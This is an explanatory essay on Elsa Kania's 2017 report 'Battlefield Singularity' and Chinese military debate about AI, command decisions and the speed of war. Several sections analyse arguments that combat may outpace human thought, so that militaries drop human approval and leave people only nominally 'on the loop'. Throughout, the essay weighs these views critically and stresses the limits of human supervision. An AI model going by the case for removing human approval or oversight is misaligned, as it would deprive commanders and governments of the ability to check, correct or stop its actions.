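# Elsa Kania's "Battlefield Singularity" (2017): Chinese military thinking on AI and the speed of war

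## The 2017 report and the Chinese military debate behind it

*Battlefield Singularity* is a report by Elsa B. Kania on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expected artificial intelligence (AI) to change war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 28 November 2017. The title comes from an idea in Chinese military writing that combat may one day move too fast for human minds to follow. Only a few pages deal with that idea. The rest surveys what PLA officers and scholars were writing about AI and what Chinese laboratories and arms makers were working on, and recommends how the United States should respond.

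Kania was then an adjunct fellow at CNAS and an independent analyst. She was fluent in Mandarin, had written her Harvard undergraduate thesis on the PLA's thinking about information warfare, and had worked for the US Department of Defense and the security company FireEye, among others. The report grew out of pieces she had written earlier that year. In February 2017 she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her written statement, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covered drones for some sixteen pages before turning to AI. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), an essay published in June on the legal and security site Lawfare, was mainly about AI. In July the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030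 and listed support for military command among the intended uses.

### Sources and scope

Kania worked from open Chinese-language sources: PLA newspapers and journals, official plans, articles by military and civilian academics, technical papers and patents. She also talked to PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University, which educates the PLA's officers. The report has more than 330 endnotes.

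This method is better for studying ideas than hardware, because an article in *PLA Daily* is good evidence that an officer holds a view but poor evidence that a weapon works. Kania wrote that she could not judge how sophisticated the reported systems were, and that some research had probably left no public trace. When she had found only one reference to an organization, such as an expert group on unmanned systems under the Central Military Commission (the Party organ that commands the PLA), she said so in a footnote. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to the same U.S. commission, still describes China's military uses of AI as "shrouded in secrecy".

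Kania used "AI" to mean narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks. She included expert systems, machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robot swarms, but not general intelligence that could match people in all areas. The "singularity" in her title therefore concerns the speed of fighting, not superintelligence.

### From mechanized to intelligentized war

Chinese military doctrine divides modernization into three phases. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as successive but often overlapping. Mechanization covers engines, armour, aircraft and ships. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is organised around information technology, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the phase the PLA expects next, in which AI is as central as information technology is to informatized warfare.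 Kania acknowledged that "smart" would also work as a translation, but she kept "intelligentized" to parallel "informatized". CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a survey of 52 Chinese articles by an American research organisation, uses "intelligent warfare" instead and describes a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

The PLA had a practical reason to want the third phase. As it put sensors and networks into its forces, it collected more data than its staffs could process, which created a bottleneck for commanders. The hope was that AI could sort the data at machine speed and so solve a problem that informatization had created.

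Sources differ on whether intelligentization creates a new kind of war or improves the old one. Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, placed it third after "digitalization" and "networkization", with all three inside China's information revolution. Two civilian scholars, Jia and Wang (2020), also reject a clean break in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (an article on AI's effect on the form of war). They treat current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, and conclude that it moves war towards an informatized war fought with intelligent units. Kania in 2017 wrote of a "stage beyond informatization" that would need deeper changes. Her wording in *Command Confrontation* (2025) suggests more continuity, with Chinese strategists tending to see AI as carrying forward a revolution in military affairs already under way. Testing whether intelligentized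 war has "arrived" therefore requires first deciding what would count as intelligentized war.

The PLA had come late to the information revolution and had watched American forces demonstrate precision warfare in the Gulf in 1991. Its leaders feared a second "generational gap" (代差) if the United States got to military AI first. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He also used the driving phrase 弯道超车, "overtaking on the bend", which reflects the idea that a follower rarely passes the leader on a straight road but may do so when the road turns. In October 2017, a month before Kania's report, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. He also urged it to speed up intelligentization,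 so the PLA was to pursue all three phases at once.

The Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh (2024) have since used the same language but are less optimistic about China's prospects. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, they see a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap with the United States in military AI, but judge that it cannot catch up in the short term.

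### An American model

Much of what the PLA wrote about AI began as commentary on the Pentagon. In American usage, an "offset" is a technological advantage meant to cancel out an opponent's strengths. The second offset gave the United States precision weapons, stealth and the networks linking them. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third, which his department came to build around AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, found that the plan appeared regularly in Chinese military publications at a time when China was still completing its own version of the second offset. Its air force had mostly older aircraft, and the J-20 stealth aircraft had only just entered low-rate production.

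According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some Chinese readers saw the strategy as a trap to lure China and Russia into an arms race or a hoax to hide American weakness, while others took it at face value as a bid for technological superiority. PLA researchers still studied its technical side closely. One project that particularly interested them was Deep Green, run in the 2000s by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which was meant to generate courses of action for a commander, compare them and predict how each would turn out. This qualifies Kania's claim, discussed below, that China's interest in command software was distinctive, since the PLA's interest was real but it had an American model to study.

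### AlphaGo

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016), published in the Chinese science journal 科技导报, repeated a description of the game as the last fortress of human intelligence. AlphaGo used one kind of neural network to estimate who was winning in a position and another to propose moves. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself, and it found moves that experts had not considered.

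The PLA reacted quickly to AlphaGo's victory. On 18 March, three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published the article from which Kania took the phrase "battlefield singularity". By 2 April, *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command, with participants from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. In August, the Joint Staff Department, writing in the Party journal *Seeking Truth*, cited the victory as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support. This last text carries the most weight because it came from a headquarters rather than an individual theorist.

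Kania wrote that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at Go had deeply informed the PLA's current thinking about AI. That is a fair account of the excitement, but the thinking was older. The PLA's official dictionary already defined an "intelligent weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s, and he announced the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution" in *PLA Daily* about six weeks before the match. Before AlphaGo, it had been natural to picture military AI as a smarter missile or drone. The match gave officers a reason to think about AI in command, because they had watched a machine do something that looked like generalship. Beyond the military, a Hoover Institution essay credits the match with helping to prompt the strong state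 support for AI that followed in China.

In *PLA Daily* in June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning his strategy. The comparison has some merit, since a Go player has to judge a whole position, give up ground in one corner for influence in another, and guess what the opponent intends. It also suited an army that had little recent combat experience and already relied on simulations and war games to develop its ideas. PLA writers thought such a program could help test plans and give trainees a harder opponent. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, strategists also concluded that an AI could devise better tactics and stratagems than a human player could.

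But Go players see the whole board, have the same pieces, take turns, and follow fixed rules, and none of this is true of war. The difference matters because of how AlphaGo learned. The program could play itself over and over because a game of Go inside a computer is a real game of Go. A simulated battle is only as good as the model of battle behind it, and the data to build that model are scarce. Kania noted that PLA researchers themselves had pointed out that an army struggles to gather complete data on its own forces, let alone the enemy's.

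Later work in China and Taiwan took the point seriously. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, list how war games differ from the games AI had mastered: the two sides are unequal, chance plays a larger and more realistic part, and single decisions carry high risk. Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, describes how researchers moved from Go to real-time strategy games as the closest equivalent to a war game. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft, where each side sees only part of the map, which showed that hidden information was not a lasting barrier. The need for a faithful model of war is a harder problem, which winning at games does not solve.

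### What Kania expected

Five of the report's expectations are definite enough to check against later events.

- China would be a peer of the United States in AI, with a chance of overtaking it. Kania thought the United States still ahead in 2017.
- Military-civil fusion (军民融合), the national policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military institutions, would help the PLA to draw on commercial AI more easily than the Pentagon could.
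- The PLA would put unusual weight on command decision support, that is, software that assesses a situation and proposes or ranks plans for a commander, who still decides. The US military seemed to her more occupied with immediate, tactical jobs such as sorting drone video.
- Swarms of cheap drones would become a weapon against costly platforms, aircraft carriers above all.
- The PLA would be less averse than the US military to taking humans "out of the loop", so that machines act with no person approving or supervising each decision.

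Nearly all of these claims are qualified with "could" or "may" in the report, and some have stronger evidence than others. For the first, Kania cited mostly civilian figures. China had passed the United States in the quantity of deep-learning papers by 2014, and Chinese teams had dominated the best-known computer-vision contest in 2016 and 2017. But she also cited LinkedIn figures showing 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States and 50,000 in China. On military-civil fusion, she described new commissions and joint laboratories, but noted that the PLA had tended to buy from the state defence industry and that private firms had trouble meeting military standards. China had shown drone swarms in public demonstrations, and a museum exhibit there depicted a swarm attacking a carrier.

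The last expectation is the weakest of the five. It rests on a few writers, on how little PLA authors had published about law and ethics, and on a reading of PLA command culture that, by Kania's own account, could count for or against it. Kania concedes in a footnote that there was unlikely to be any consensus within the PLA on removing humans and says only that it was still noteworthy that officers discussed it openly, a much smaller claim than readers tend to take from the report.

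Kania found no formal, official PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of AI in warfare. She warned that she used "the PLA" as shorthand, since technical officers and operational commanders probably had different views of AI. She called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". She also noticed a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in PLA writing, though some writers were sceptical. In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin published a call for "cool thinking", arguing that AI is not all-powerful and should serve actual military needs.

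### Advice to Washington

Kania addressed her recommendations to the US government, chiefly the Defense Department. She wanted the department to fund research on Chinese military AI and run war games in which the two sides had different command cultures. She supported tighter screening of Chinese investment and possible limits on the transfer of machine-learning chips, but doubted that any control could stop knowledge from spreading. She put more faith in research funding, closer work with private companies, and the recruitment and training of talent. She considered a proposed 10 percent cut to the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems a step in the wrong direction. Her remaining proposals concerned accidents and escalation. A working group of military and technical experts would study how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The department would test systems for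 reliability and likely accidents before fielding them, and look into "circuit breakers" that could halt a malfunctioning system. It would also consider backing unofficial or semi-official talks with China on the risks. She thought an outright ban on autonomous weapons infeasible, and hoped instead for agreement on what the United States, China and Russia all wished to avoid, beginning with an unintended war.

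## The battlefield singularity: the argument that war will outrun human thought

Kania attributed the idea of a battlefield singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but all three endnotes to the passage cite a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, published on the PLA's news site, China Military Online. Its title translates as "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Paul Scharre quotes the key sentence in English in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen predicted that AI and "human-machine integration" (人机融合) would make combat faster and faster until it reached a "singularity" (奇点). The human brain could then no longer keep up with events, and people would have to hand over most decisions to "highly intelligent machines".

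In Kania's summary, people keep an important role after that point. Commanders would move from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", with ultimate authority but without taking part in each combat decision. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded, and armies would have to reorganise to suit. Some later versions of the argument go further. By 2025 Scharre was describing a tipping point at which humans would have to be "completely out of the loop".

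Neither Kania nor Scharre reports what evidence Chen gave, so any statement of the argument is partly a reconstruction. The argument seems to need four steps, which rely on what is now called the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's description of fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

1. The side that completes its OODA loop faster wins.
2. AI speeds up every part of the loop except human judgment.
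3. Rival militaries therefore cut out human approvals, for fear of being the slower side.
4. People end up planning and supervising, and no longer decide on each action.

### "Singularity" and "hyperwar"

Chinese writers were also discussing the technological singularity. *奇点降临* (2016), an essay on AlphaGo in the science journal 科技导报, said the term usually means the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Its author preferred a stricter definition, the moment when a computer can design a better computer than itself. After that, machines would improve on their own and people would no longer lead the process.

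Chen's idea requires neither. A machine that could only track missiles and shoot at them could cause a singularity in one part of a war, if it worked faster than people could follow. The acceleration also has a different source, because it comes from two armies each trying to act before the other. PLA writers have since turned to general AI as well, for example in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which first appeared in *PLA Daily*.

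"Hyperwar" is closer to what Chen had in mind, although it refers to a whole kind of war rather than the point at which people can no longer keep up with one. The retired American general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word in a July 2017 article, sixteen months after Chen's. A year later, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (Allen and Husain, 2018) described hyperwar as a distinct form of war that would unfold at a speed nobody could fully predict. Allen and Husain also looked beyond command, arguing that the number of troops a country could field and sustain had largely decided conventional wars, and that autonomous systems could break that link by taking over soldiers' work.

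### Speed and victory

The case for speed is clearest when a fight consists of repeated exchanges. If one side keeps changing the situation before the other has finished responding, the slower side's orders are always out of date. Deep Green, the Pentagon command project that PLA researchers studied, was meant to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle".

Li Shihua and two co-authors wrote in *PLA Daily* (2021) that the loop had already shrunk from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 there was almost no delay, because the drone that found a target could also strike it. They wrote that decisions based only on a commander's experience now looked dull and slow.

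Li and his co-authors give no source for these figures, which probably measure the time from finding a target to hitting it rather than the pace of a whole war. Even if the figures are accurate, they only partly support Chen's argument. The loop became more than 400 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, before modern AI and while people still chose the targets. The American loops in Afghanistan and Iraq were the fastest of their day, yet neither war ended quickly, which suggests that speed helps a great deal in an exchange of fire but is much less certain to win a war.

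### What ten seconds are worth

Physical movement, like judgment, limits how much AI can speed up war. AI can sort sensor data and compare plans quickly, but it cannot make a supply ship sail much faster. Jia and Wang accept that AI speeds up Boyd's cycle, and they count this as one more advantage within informatized war.

The time a person takes to decide matters more when the other steps are fast. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors need 5 seconds to find a target, a person needs 60 seconds to decide, and a weapon needs 5 seconds to act. If an AI system made the decision in 1 second, the total would fall from 70 seconds to 11, or to 21 with a 10-second check by a person.

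| | Sensing | Decision | Human approval | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 5 s | 60 s | none | 5 s | 70 s |
| AI decides, person approves | 5 s | 1 s | 10 s | 5 s | 21 s |
| AI decides alone | 5 s | 1 s | none | 5 s | 11 s |

Human approval now takes 10 of the loop's 21 seconds. If approval takes *h* seconds and everything else takes *m* seconds, removing the approval makes the loop 1 + *h*/*m* times as fast, which here is 1 + 10/11, or about 1.9. But if the action is moving troops for ten hours instead of firing a weapon, *m* is 36,006 seconds, and removing the approval saves about 0.03 percent of the time.

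The strength of Chen's argument is that *h*/*m* grows as machines improve. A ten-second check would have added only a seventh to the original 70-second loop, but it nearly doubles the 11-second one. As the rest of the system gets faster, keeping a person in it causes a proportionally larger delay. For this to happen across a whole war, though, *m* has to become small everywhere, and in much of war *m* depends on fuel, roads and distance.

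### The pressure to drop human approval

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions, but made them faster. Scharre quoted him in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published in December 2025. Scharre called the danger an arms race in speed, in which militaries automate because they fear others will, even if they are uncomfortable doing so.

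The same worry appeared in a 2020 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Its author wrote that the technology was still too weak to be reliable, but that no great power would dare to fall behind. The author also thought human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions.

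This trap exists only where a faster but worse decision beats a slower but better one, which often isn't the case. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents, and there is no advantage in shooting down friendly aircraft sooner. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. But he expected the final test to be what works in battle, and officers may change their minds in a war.

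Militaries can also take a middle course and give approval in advance. A captain who switches a warship's defences to automatic is allowing the system to shoot at anything that fits a certain pattern for a set time. This saves the ten seconds in each engagement, and every shot still depends on a human decision. But the captain makes that decision earlier, knowing less about what will appear on the radar.

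### Supervising a battle too fast to follow

In Chen's end state, people are supposed to hold ultimate authority over a battle that, by Chen's own account, their brains cannot keep up with. In the example above, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to notice and stop a mistake will be ready only when the 11-second loop is almost over. No supervisor could check hundreds of simultaneous engagements one by one. The supervisor can change the system's instructions or shut it down but cannot correct a particular shot, so at that speed being on the loop is not much different from being out of it.

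Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes the move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop as already under way, as AI becomes faster and weapons more sophisticated. Kania thought this shift put American policy in question. When she wrote, the Pentagon was planning for "centaur" teams that combined human intuition with machine calculation. She suggested that such teams might suit the immediate future but prove infeasible in the parts of war that moved at machine speed.

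Scharre draws on the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who expects the centaur to give way to a "shepherd model" in which machines are the experts and people oversee them. In the 2025 interview, Scharre compared the commander to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but cannot step in during play.

He also gives a reason to expect the reorganisation that Chen predicted. Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because one person can directly command only a few subordinate units, usually three to five. AI has no such limit, and if it could coordinate thousands of drones at once, the intermediate layers of command might become a hindrance. Scharre thought swarming on that scale was probably decades away, if it came at all.

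### Missiles, computer networks and campaigns

The argument is strongest for missile defence, where it was true long before Chen wrote. Since at least the 1980s, countries have had air and missile defences, including on US Navy warships, that can detect and shoot down incoming threats without a separate human decision for each one. If a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds, the 11-second loop in the example is fast enough to save the ship, but the 21-second loop is not. However, crews have seldom used these automatic modes in combat, so there is less experience of how they behave than their age suggests.

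Cyber operations are the other good case. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, summarises Scharre's view this way: AI is in its native environment there, and attacks already move at machine speed, while logistics slow physical war. Yet some of the work has still moved at human speed. The Conficker worm spread across the internet by itself, but human programmers designed each new variant. Scharre expected future malware to adapt without them, which would remove that delay.

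The argument is weak for campaigns, in which armies move, fight and resupply over weeks or months. Seconds saved in a headquarters hardly matter if the troops need a day to arrive. Faster observation can even slow a war. Scharre said that drones in Ukraine can see forces gathering for an assault, which has helped keep the front lines static.

For a few kinds of fighting the singularity is already here, and the disagreement is about how far it will spread. Scharre expects the machine-speed part of war to grow over several decades until it covers an entire front, with thousands of drones on each side and AI constantly finding new targets for missiles. This is possible, but besides making decisions quickly, both sides would have to build, supply and replace all those drones, and that work remains slow.

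### Bad data and deception

A fast decision is only useful if it is right often enough, and that depends on the data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the whereabouts of leaders. Its managers judged KGB agents by how much they reported, so the agents fed it worthless information. Scharre argues that even with better reporting, nobody could train such a system or test its predictions, because nobody knows what the data before a surprise attack would look like.

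Li and his co-authors in *PLA Daily* described the commander's position similarly, with incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries and unclear rules of engagement. Under these conditions someone has to judge what matters and which risks are worth taking, and faster calculation does not settle either question. Chen could reply that many tactical decisions need no such judgment, since a missile heading for a ship has to be shot down. That reply works well for the ship's defences but poorly for an admiral's decision about whether the ship should be there.

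Deception also gives the slower side a way to fight back, because it can try to mislead an enemy AI that it cannot outpace. Li and his co-authors expected that intelligentized war would produce its own countermeasures, including false data used as bait. The 2020 article in *PLA Daily* likewise warned that algorithms built on big data remained fragile when an enemy poisoned the data. A military that fears this will want a person to check the AI's output, which takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

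Li and his co-authors gave dramatic figures on speed, but they did not recommend handing decisions over to machines. They warned that AI systems were full of "black boxes" with blind spots that people could not predict, and that the risk grew with the machine's autonomy. They wrote that the danger would be incalculable and hard to control if unmanned systems came to do much of the fighting among themselves.

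### Flash war

Scharre had known the idea from the start, since he wrote the preface to Kania's report. Before joining CNAS, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Chen was interested in how armies would fight after the singularity, whereas Scharre mainly worries that nobody would be able to stop them.

Scharre compares automated warfare to the stock market, where algorithms trade in milliseconds and have sometimes caused "flash crashes", sudden price collapses that no one intended. In a "flash war", the automated forces of two countries would react to each other and escalate before their governments understood what was happening. Stock exchanges deal with crashes through circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre favours circuit breakers for military AI, as Kania did in 2017, but he admits that there is no good way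 to pause a war. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but two countries at war would each have to restrain their own systems and trust the other to do the same.

He also argues that people can follow instructions that are hard to give a machine. A government can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and rely on him to work out what that means. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The case shows the value of having enough time to doubt the screen and call the radar station, and a race for speed would take that time away. It is only one good decision, though, and Petrov himself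 put his odds of being right at about even, so it does not prove that people generally do better than machines in such a crisis.

Chinese writers disagree about how much AI adds to this danger. The 2020 *PLA Daily* article argued that when one side decides faster, the other has less time to respond, which gives both more reason to strike first. Jia and Wang concluded that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers and leave nuclear stability intact. Both could be right, because a secure nuclear arsenal discourages a deliberate attack but does less to stop two automated forces from starting a fight that neither government ordered.

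Scharre has been fairly consistent about timing. In his book he called a battlefield singularity unlikely in the near or even the medium term, and in a later interview he said that it might take several decades. CNAS's notice of the interview, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), nonetheless describes the world as "hurtling toward" one. One reason he expects it to take so long is that militaries adopt technology slowly. He estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the frontier in its use of AI, and that a lead of some months between American and Chinese laboratories therefore made little difference.

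### How widely PLA writers shared Chen's view

Many Chinese writers agreed with Chen that AI would make war faster, but far fewer are known to have agreed that people would have to surrender most decisions. The AI-dominated battlefield in CNA's survey is consistent with Chen's prediction, but autonomous weapons can also fight under close human direction. In *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida (2022) describes a debate with a milder expectation, that "human-machine collaborative decision making" would be the norm, with AI and human officers complementing each other.

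Kania reported that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi also expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. She doubted that the PLA would move to full autonomy soon, partly because its commanders liked to keep control themselves. Chen was writing as an individual scholar at an army college, and a striking phrase has made his article better known abroad than its standing in the PLA would suggest.

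## Human control of command decisions in Chinese military thought

Chen Hanghui expected people to supervise battles that machines fought. Whether supervision amounts to control depends on what the supervisor knows and can still change. The usual terms, "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, describe only where a person stands in a process. PLA writers had begun to use them by 2017, and Kania found them in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. The terms work fairly well for a missile battery but less well for a headquarters, where the commander's decision comes at the end of a long chain of work by other people and, increasingly, by software.

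### Approval without knowledge

Suppose software drafts a sixty-page plan for an air campaign and the commander, who has two minutes, approves it unread. The commander is in the loop, since nothing happens without a signature, but the signature has no effect on which plan goes ahead. If one plan in twenty contains a serious mistake, so will one in twenty approved plans. Reading closely enough to catch half of these mistakes would cut that to about one in forty.

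Generals have long signed plans they barely read, but they could ask the staff officers who wrote them why they preferred one landing beach to another, and learn over the years which officers were too optimistic. A general can judge a new AI system only by its past performance, and an army that has fought no recent war has little record of that. The general is still responsible for the result. But people can be responsible for decisions over which they had no real influence, so requiring a human to bear responsibility does not guarantee human control.

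Kania raised the harder case of an officer who chooses a target after careful thought, but relies on intelligence that machine learning has processed nearly in full. She asked whether such a person is really "in the loop" and informed. If the software has labelled a column of fuel trucks as missile launchers, the officer can reason well and still order the wrong strike. Kania pointed out that most of the worry about human control was about lethal autonomous weapons, while an error in an analysis system, or an enemy's tampering with its data, could corrupt a decision that looked entirely human.

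The American researchers Elise Annett and James Giordano have since taken up the same problem. They call such systems "epistemic actors", according to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), because the software determines which data count and which options reach the commander. Their *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes how the human role in decisions weakens as AI moves from analysing information to recommending and directing action. Stanislav Petrov was better placed in 1983 than Kania's officer, because he could check the missile alarm against ground radars. To control a decision, a person needs time to examine it and a source of information that the machine has not filtered.

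### Command culture

Kania thought the PLA's habits of command could make it either more or less inclined to use AI. Its senior officers were reluctant to let subordinates make decisions. Information technology had made this worse by encouraging "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a senior commander bypasses intermediate headquarters to direct a tactical unit or even a weapon system. Kania thought the practice could reflect an immature bureaucracy and distrust of subordinates.

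Commanders with these habits could see AI as a way to depend less on unreliable people. The PLA had trouble finding well-educated personnel, and its leaders repeatedly called for more political work to keep the troops loyal to the Party. It also had a tradition of treating war as a science. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander in the Northern Theater Command, hoped that big data and cloud computing would make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Robert Work predicted that authoritarian regimes that saw people as weaknesses would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

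Chinese leaders who will not let mid-ranking officers make command decisions may not let AI make them either. The Central Military Commission kept China's missiles and its space, cyber and electronic warfare forces under its own control. The PLA is also the Party's army rather than the state's, so any AI that seemed to challenge the Party's authority would be a political problem. Kania gave a civilian example from 2017, when Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party as corrupt and incompetent. She also warned that AI systems often need more highly skilled operators, so an army that turns to AI because it lacks skilled people may not have the people to run it.

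A forecast that allows for opposite outcomes is hard to prove wrong, but it becomes easier to test if we ask whose judgment the machine would replace. Software that shows a general every battalion and drafts its orders takes over work from the staff and junior commanders and gives the general more control, while software that opens fire by itself takes a decision away from the general. The culture that Kania described should therefore favour decision support over autonomy. That preference would also make Chen's problem of speed worse, because a more detailed picture gives the general more to approve.

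Liu Guozhi considered human-machine "hybrid" intelligence (人机混合) the highest form of future intelligence. It seems to avoid the choice between human and machine decisions, and the PLA was also funding research on human-machine "fusion" and "coordination". But Kania noted that PLA writers had mostly adapted these ideas from American texts without clearly defining them. A hybrid still needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the software, and Liu's remark does not include one.

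### How much to delegate

Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Science and two co-authors gave the most precise answer in the Chinese debate in an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article. They divided command into levels and gave AI less authority at each higher level. Iida summarised their article in the original Japanese version of his survey, published in 2020.

| Level | Typical decisions | Who should decide |
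|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting fire, especially in air, missile and network defence | Mainly AI |
| Campaign | Planning, assigning tasks, allocating resources | People, with part of the authority passing to AI |
| Strategic | Senior appointments, starting and ending a war, weapons of mass destruction | People, with AI only assisting |

The Chinese military thinkers discussed in "Battlefield Singularity" wanted AI in charge at the tactical level because they thought human reactions were slow enough to cause defeat. But they wanted people to directly command operations that were politically sensitive, had a special purpose or took place in a complex environment. At the strategic level, they thought people should keep the final decision no matter how much AI improved.

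The exception in this scheme is hard to apply. Shooting down an aircraft is a tactical act, but in a crisis over Taiwan it could start a war, so someone has to recognise the danger before the system fires. To do this in advance, commanders would need to foresee which encounters will be sensitive, and waiting until the aircraft appears brings back the human delay that Yuan and his co-authors wanted to remove.

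Among the other writers in Iida's survey, Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further than Chen, expecting advances in neural networks to let AI make strategic decisions without human involvement. Wang Ronghui of an army academy for armoured forces thought instead that people would stay at the centre of the OODA loop, because machines could not surpass human creativity or the ability to improvise. Dong Jianmin, writing in another military newspaper, *China National Defense News*, thought that AI would break the PLA's existing system of command from the top straight down to the lowest unit, because no commander could absorb so much information in time.

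Iida saw no consensus, although many writers insisted on human authority over high-level decisions. The writers had not agreed on a name for the joint decision-making that most of them expected. Iida also cited the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, who had noticed a divide between enthusiastic theorists and more reluctant practitioners. This divide matters when reading the PLA press because theorists write most of the articles, while practitioners would have to use the systems.

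The disagreement continued after the arrival of ChatGPT. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, of which 132 mentioned intelligentization. Some of them expected AI to take over decisions in phases:

1. A commander asks a language model about similar wars in history.
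2. The model turns the commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, for fire, and eventually for a whole operation.
3. AI takes part in everything from planning to combat, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

These writers cited AI's exam results as a reason to expect the last phase. On the US bar exam, for example, AI had scored higher than 90 percent of candidates. Unlike war, though, an exam has fixed questions, and nobody is trying to sabotage the candidate's answers. The optimists had a better argument in their analogy with London's horses. Early in the twentieth century, some 300,000 horses covered the city's streets in manure, a problem that seemed insoluble until cars replaced them. The optimists suggested that new forms of war may likewise make many present difficulties irrelevant. The analogy is a fair warning against judging military AI only by its current faults,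 but it doesn't show which faults will disappear.

Writers in the same newspaper warned that AI had no ethics or empathy, did not understand the laws of war and might kill innocent people, so humans should stay in the loop. Some argued that people would remain supreme on the battlefield until the technological singularity, which leaves open what happens afterwards. Takagi concluded that the PLA was well aware of the dangers. Kania had observed that PLA authors had written little about the legal and ethical side of military AI, but Takagi's survey shows that they were writing about it regularly by 2023. How they would behave in a war cannot be inferred from these writings.

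### *PLA Daily* in 2026

Articles from 2026 focus more on how AI affects a commander's judgment. In June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao discussed "precision command", the use of detailed data to direct operations closely. They wrote that too much information could create new kinds of uncertainty instead of removing the old, and that a commander who waited for a complete picture would miss opportunities. They also warned senior officers against interfering so much that they stifled their subordinates' initiative, which suggests that officers still worried about the skip-echelon command Kania had described nine years earlier.

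In July, *PLA Daily* published a call for better intelligentized command and control. In October, it published an article proposing "flexible command", in which authority could shift as a battle changed, but only within centralised and unified command. This is close to the compromise one would expect from Kania's two-sided forecast, since the leadership wants the speed that comes from delegating authority but also wants to be able to take it back.

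Later that month, another piece in *PLA Daily* opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against the commander's will. In a Marxist army, citing Engels is an ideologically acceptable way to say that officers' preferences may not decide how far automation goes. This idea resembles Chen's view that competition leaves armies little choice.

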